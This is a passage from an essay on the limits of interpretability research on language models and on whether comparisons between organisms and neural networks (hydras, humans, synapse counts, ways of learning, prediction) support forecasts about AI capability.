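Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that networks that perform well are often badly organised inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, they compared pairs of tiny networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and a program produced variations on them, generation after generation. The researchers trained the other in the standard way to copy the finished picture.

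In the Picbreeder network, changing a single parameter could open and close the skull's mouth. Changes to the conventionally trained network mostly distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues say the conventional network has a fractured, entangled representation, meaning that it stores one idea in several unconnected pieces and mixes unrelated ideas together. They suggest that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at creative work and at learning new things.

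Their comparison clearly shows that networks with identical outputs can work very differently inside, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. A network that only has to copy one picture gains nothing from storing a mouth as a unit, whereas a model trained on enormous amounts of text can use the same piece of knowledge in many places. Claude's feature for 6 and 9 is an example. The two routes from Dallas to Austin are closer to what Kumar's group expect, and a large model could well be orderly in some areas and fractured in others.

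### How partial the methods are

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The cases they published are successes, and they estimate that even their explanations of these cases capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method relies on a substitute model that doesn't match the original exactly, so their diagrams include errors that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, which leaves out part of the computation.

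Experiments that change activations are an imperfect check on the diagrams. To make the model give a synonym when prompted for an opposite, researchers had to set the relevant features to six times their normal strength. Such a large change may put a model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Changes with specific, predicted effects, such as switching the answer from Austin to Sacramento, are more convincing than changes that only damage performance.

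Feature labels can also mislead. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeated the line-break study on other models, found that automatically generated labels often missed what features do in counting. Gurnee and colleagues had a related difficulty when they first tried probes alone, without success, because they didn't yet know which quantities the model kept separate. Jonas and Kording had the same problem with their microprocessor.

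The methods also cover a shrinking part of what the leading systems do. A circuit diagram explains how a model produces one token in one pass. A model that reasons at length before answering may produce many thousands of tokens, and an error or a good idea anywhere among them can decide the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also two years old, and nobody has published a comparable account of how a current model writes a long proof or finds a fault in a large program.

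Despite these limits, a single well-tested case is enough to refute the claim that language models never plan ahead. But researchers can't infer how often models plan from a collection of successful cases, or conclude that they don't plan from a failed search.

### Which uses of "just" survive

The claim that a network "just memorises" was true of the addition network early in training but false once it generalised. It is also false of the Othello network and, as a general claim, of large language models. Large language models do memorise a great deal, though, and only tests on a particular task can show how much of a good answer comes from memory. The claim that a model "just picks the next word without looking ahead" is false of Claude 3.5 Haiku when it writes at least some rhymes.

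"It just predicts the next token" still accurately describes a model's output, and the line-break circuit only helps with that prediction. But the circuit is far more complicated than a table of which word usually comes next. "It just multiplies matrices" is also still accurate if we add some simple non-linear steps, since every circuit found so far consists of these operations.

Claims that a network has a poor model of the world hold up best when they are about a particular network and subject. The taxi models lacked a coherent map of New York, even though their next turns were nearly perfect. Someone who had seen only those turns would have been wrong to trust the models on a day with roadworks.

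These findings don't settle whether a network understands anything, but they do count against one reason for denying it. An addition circuit or an editable board is evidence that a network does more than look up replies, unlike the Blockhead that Millière and Buckner discuss. But a pocket calculator also does more than look up answers, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. The findings don't affect Searle's argument, because he allowed the program in his Chinese room to have any internal structure.

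Some philosophers define "understanding" in ways that let researchers find out by experiment how much a network understands. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the addition network as having moved from memorisation to "principled understanding", because it learned the principle behind the separate facts. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the Othello network as a system with an internal model of its subject, connected to that subject by fixed rules such as which token stands for which square.

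Other people think understanding a game requires more than tracking the board. The Othello network trained on random games tracks the board almost perfectly, but nothing in its training distinguished good moves from bad ones, or winning from losing. Whether it understands Othello depends on whether understanding includes knowing what the players are trying to do.

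## Where organisms and neural networks differ

Some people reject the hydra comparison as a false analogy because hydras and humans are alive and language models aren't. Whether the differences matter depends on how people use the comparison. They use it both as a counterexample and as a forecast, and a forecast needs much more support.

### A counterexample and a forecast

Human beings are a counterexample to the claim that nothing made of simple parts can do mathematics. *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008) discusses the method of answering an argument with another of the same form whose flaw is obvious. One real case is enough to refute the claim, and it has to resemble a neural network only in the respects that the critic's argument mentions.

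A hydra can't do mathematics and a human, with far more cells, can. Some people infer from this that a large enough neural network will be able to do whatever people do. One case isn't enough to support that forecast, which also requires that networks share whatever made humans intelligent and that making them larger provides more of it.

A critic can avoid the human counterexample by adding a premise that doesn't apply to humans, such as "nothing that learned only from text can do arithmetic". The critic can base such a premise on any difference between organisms and networks, but then needs evidence for it. The premise about text is false, because GPT-3 learned only from text and could add two-digit numbers.

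### When an analogy supports its conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that an argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that a further feature of one plausibly belongs to the other too. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and some have moons.

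John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two things the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. Comparing the lengths of the two lists is a poor way to judge an analogy, because many similarities are irrelevant. For example, "is the same colour as" and "is the same length as" follow the same logical rules, but the fact that swans of the same colour often gather in groups is no reason to think that lines of the same length do.

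The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required a causal link between the shared features and the further one. Paul Bartha's more flexible standard requires a clear connection between these features in the familiar case, and no critical difference that would break it in the new one. Benjamin Franklin's 1749 argument about lightning does well by this standard. He listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour and crackling noise, and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause linking these properties, but they reliably occurred together in the laboratory. Reid, by contrast, knew of only one inhabited planet, so he couldn't tell whether having a moon had anything to do with life.

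In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks the strength of an analogy depends on the fact behind it. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that they were mountain tops. He was right because sunlight and shadows work the same way on the moon as on Earth. Physicists who thought heat was a fluid could list many similarities between heat and fluids, but they wrongly concluded that the total amount of heat never changes.

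By these standards, the forecast needs a fact about what makes both brains and networks intelligent, and evidence that size is part of it. The counterexample needs neither, because it uses humans only to show that one argument against networks fails.

### What would correspond to a cell?

The forecast is that a larger network will be more intelligent, but it is unclear which of a network's parts to compare with an animal's. An artificial neuron plays roughly the role of a nerve cell, since both combine many signals into one. A parameter is more like a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, because both affect how strongly one unit influences another. *Understanding Foundation Models* (2024) equated parameters with synapses and calculated that the largest language model had 0.3% as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. It also cautioned against trusting the comparison, because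 synapses involve many biochemical processes and keep changing throughout life, while a model's parameters stay fixed after training unless somebody trains it further.

The number of synapses is also uncertain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and 164 trillion, plus or minus 17%, for the neocortex. If the neocortex estimate is right, the whole brain must have more than 100 trillion.

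Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, note that the human brain has 100 trillion synapses and that real neurons behave in more complicated ways than artificial ones. They suggest that human-level intelligence might therefore require 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. They are arguing for hardware that could run such models, but say they don't know whether AI will need them. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that many neuroscience results seem to make each synapse equivalent to thousands of parameters.

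The table compares these figures with a model of a trillion parameters, about the size that Wright and colleagues give for today's largest.

| What counts as one parameter | Parameters needed to match a human brain | Compared with a trillion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 86 billion | about a twelfth |
| One synapse | 100 to 1,000 trillion | 100 to 1,000 times |
| A thousandth of a synapse | at least 10¹⁷ | at least 100,000 times |
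| Highest figure from Wright and colleagues | 10²¹ | a billion times |

The model is therefore anywhere from 12 times as large as a human brain to a billion times smaller.

Reproducing what one nerve cell does might take a whole artificial network. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a simulated cell from the cortex, millisecond by millisecond. Their 2021 paper, reprinted in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), reports that the networks needed five to eight layers. *Functional Connectome* (2022) describes the network as having seven layers of 128 artificial neurons, or about 900 in all. A single layer of 128 was enough when the simulated cell lacked NMDA receptors, molecules that help a cell respond especially strongly to signals that arrive together.

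This result shows how much computation it takes to imitate the cell's output in detail, which may be much more than the cell's job requires. Simulating the electrical behaviour of every transistor in a calculator, for example, takes far more computation than doing the calculator's sums.

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joe Carlsmith compared calculations per second instead of parts. One of his methods gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Figures in *More than MACs* (2025) allow a rough check. If neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average and the brain has 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, it handles 70 to 700 trillion signals a second. Counting each signal as one multiplication puts the brain within Carlsmith's range, though the paper calls this way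 of counting "undoubtedly reductive". Carlsmith's condition about software matters more for the forecast, because finding the right software may be the hard part.

Because it is unclear what in a neural network corresponds to a cell, we can't tell from the forecast how large a network would have to be. This uncertainty doesn't affect the counterexample, which doesn't depend on matching the parts of a brain to the parts of a network.

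### Nobody enlarged a hydra into a human

The lineages of hydras and humans separated from a common ancestor more than half a billion years ago, and both have been evolving ever since. In the human lineage, selection changed the types of cell, how they connect and how the body develops, as well as the number of cells. Comparing a hydra with a human therefore doesn't show what happens when an organism simply gets larger.

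The forecast may fail the first part of Bartha's standard on the evidence from organisms alone, because having more cells has no clear connection to being able to do mathematics. Elephants have far more cells than people, and yeast that researchers bred for size ended up with more cells than a hydra but no new behaviour.

Including selection could improve the forecast. Evolution and training both select arrangements that work, and a larger nervous system or network makes more arrangements possible. But selection doesn't reliably lead to mathematics. None of the roughly 10,000 living species of cnidarians, the group that includes hydras, can do any. However, evolution never selected cnidarians for mathematics, whereas developers train models on it directly. Networks may therefore learn mathematics much more easily than animals did, which makes the comparison a poor guide in either direction.

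Forecasters also have better evidence about neural networks than any animal can provide. Franklin needed an analogy because nobody had yet tested his idea on lightning, and he ended his argument with "Let the experiment be made." Developers have already trained networks of many sizes, and scaling laws and test results allow much more specific predictions than a comparison with a hydra does.

How organisms and neural networks came about doesn't affect the counterexample, which requires only that humans are made of cells and can do mathematics.

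### Parts with goals of their own

The biologist Michael Levin, who studies how cells behave together, says in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* that he has staked his laboratory career on taking goals, preferences, memory and problem-solving in cells and tissues seriously. He uses "goal" broadly enough to say that a thermostat has tiny goals.

Cells can correct a disrupted arrangement in ways that a neural network's parameters cannot. In 2012, Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin studied tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and nostrils had formed in the wrong places. As the tadpoles grew into frogs, many of these organs moved to roughly normal positions, sometimes by unusual routes. Similarly, the cells of a shredded hydra can join up into a new animal. If someone shuffles a network's parameters, they stay shuffled until a training program changes them. Cells also differ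 from parameters in that they take in food, repair themselves and divide.

Humans are a counterexample to the claim that nothing made of simple parts is intelligent, even if their cells have goals and memories. Such cells aren't simple, but the molecules they consist of are. A critic might reply that molecules also have some of these abilities, and Levin does say that small networks of interacting chemicals can learn. But then lifeless chemicals have the property that was supposed to set living cells apart, and the critic needs another reason to deny that neural networks have it.

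Levin thinks that even simple algorithms have "unexpected competencies", and he doesn't use cells to argue against AI. He advises against hiring an AI engineer who claims to know what a system can do because engineers built it and understand its pieces. He prefers to find out by experiment which methods work on a system, such as rewiring for a clock, training for a dog and conversation for a person. By that test, a chatbot has something in common with a person, because people can change what it does by explaining what they want. That makes explanation a useful way to control a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has goals of its own.

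The forecast would be doubtful if intelligence depended on parts that keep themselves alive, because adding parameters to a network doesn't add such parts. Arithmetic is unlikely to depend on them, since a calculator can do it. Wanting things and feeling pain more plausibly depend on them, since both may have developed because animals have to stay alive. The objection is therefore much weaker against a forecast that larger models will prove harder theorems than against a forecast that they will have feelings.

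### Different ways of learning

Developers train networks by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from an error to find how each parameter should change. *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025) notes that nobody has ever observed backpropagation in an animal brain, and presents a model of language learning that doesn't use it.

Language models also need far more text than people do. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would take in about a billion words in 20 years. DeepMind's Chinchilla learned from roughly a thousand times as many.

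*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* questions the common explanation that children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. It argues that most of this input is repetitive, and that deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It also points out that a language model can memorise whole pages after training on them once, which hardly any human can do. It speculates that brains learn general ideas well because they have an enormous number of connections relative to the little data they receive. It proposes testing this by training a network of several trillion parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset.

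If that idea is right, size matters in brains, but companies that increase parameters and data together aren't copying what makes brains work. These differences weaken the forecast because they make it less likely that the same thing produces intelligence in brains and networks. They could also favour networks, since backpropagation may be a better way to learn than whatever brains use. As with the other differences, a critic who uses them against the counterexample would have to show that intelligence requires the brain's way of learning.

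### The problem of imitation

Language models learn from what people have written, which makes their human-like behaviour harder to interpret than an animal's. A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry, that must be hard" has learned from a vast number of written descriptions of sympathy, whereas a chimpanzee that puts an arm around the loser of a fight didn't learn to do so from such descriptions.

Under Bayes' rule, a behavior is evidence of concern to the extent that it is more likely with concern than without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chimpanzee puts an arm around the loser of a fight 50% of the time if it cares about the loser and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the gesture is good evidence of concern. Suppose also that a chatbot would write a sympathetic sentence 95% of the time if it cared and 90% of the time if it didn't. The ratio is about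 1.06, so the sentence is almost no evidence.

The problem also arises with people. A toddler who says sorry because a parent insisted hasn't given much evidence of remorse. The problem is less serious for tasks that a model can't complete by copying. For example, a correct proof of a new theorem is good evidence of mathematical ability, whether a person or a model wrote it.

Networks can learn by imitating human text, but our ancestors had no library written by more intelligent animals. This complicates the forecast, because networks can start to sound human much sooner than the comparison with evolution suggests, and some of the improvement in larger models may come from better copying. Human text also helps less with going beyond human ability, so a forecast that networks will do so depends more on reinforcement learning with checkable problems. Imitation doesn't affect the counterexample,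 which uses no evidence about how models behave.

### Prediction as a common principle

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks brains and language models are alike in the way that matters most. In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he proposes that prediction is the basis of intelligence and perhaps of life. He notes that birds and aeroplanes fly by different means, but the same physics explains how both can fly. If prediction similarly explained intelligence in both brains and language models, it would be the sort of fact that Norton says an analogy needs.

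He means this literally. In *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he told the Harvard Gazette that computational neuroscience's premise about brains is "not that they are like computers, but that they are computers". According to Poggio Lab, the MIT group that interviewed him, he holds that language models have real intelligence and aren't imitating it.

Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence as the ability to "model, predict, and influence one's future", and says that every living thing has some. A hydra therefore counts as intelligent. Knowing that an animal predicts, like knowing that it is a collection of cells, doesn't help us work out whether it can do mathematics. In a later chapter, Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he compares the control systems of dams and cars to a hydra's nerve net, because they model only simple, local things, and compares recent AI to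 brains. All these systems make predictions, so the distinction depends on how complicated those predictions are.

Language models fit the last part of his definition less well than the rest. During pre-training, a model's predictions don't affect the text that comes next. When a model generates text, it influences its own later input, and if it can edit files or send messages, it influences other things too. But bad predictions can kill an animal, whereas a chatbot keeps running as long as a company pays for it.

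GPT-2 was better than people at predicting the next token but far less capable, which is a problem for the idea that better prediction means more intelligence. "Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting" treats this as unsolved and suggests that people are better at predicting the tokens that matter. Agüera y Arcas could also reply that people predict many things besides text. Either answer would preserve the idea, but only by making intelligence depend on what a system predicts.

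Antikythera's *Generality* describes tests in which chatbots that answered immediately made the same kinds of mistake as people who answer quickly. The chatbots avoided many of these mistakes when they wrote out their reasoning first. *Generality* suggests that a single mechanism may produce both fast and slow thinking, in people as well as in models. But imitation could produce the same results, because people's typical mistakes appear throughout the text that models learn from, along with discussions of the psychological tests themselves.

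The same chapter describes language models with about ten million parameters that could follow and reason about simple stories. It places them very roughly "in the ballpark" of a bee's brain, but cautions readers about such comparisons. A bee has about a million neurons and, by the usual estimate, a billion synapses, so the models have ten times as many parameters as a bee has neurons, but only a hundredth as many as it has synapses. The models also learned from stories that a larger model wrote in the language of three- and four-year-olds, whereas nobody gave bees examples of how to behave.

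Brain scans test the likeness more directly. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) used the activations of seven models that handle several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound, to predict people's brain responses. The correlations, averaged over 1,000 brain areas, ranged from 0.34 to 0.38, which corresponds to about 11% to 14% of the variation. The true likeness is probably greater, because brain scans are noisy. The largest model predicted the responses best, but one with 9 billion parameters did better than three with about 30 billion.

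The correlations show that brains and models have something in common, but not that they work the same way, because two systems that respond to the same sights and sounds will agree to some extent however they are built. A mercury thermometer and an electronic one agree almost perfectly, though they work on different principles. To support the forecast, researchers would have to show that what the models share with the brain is what makes people intelligent, and that larger models have more of it.
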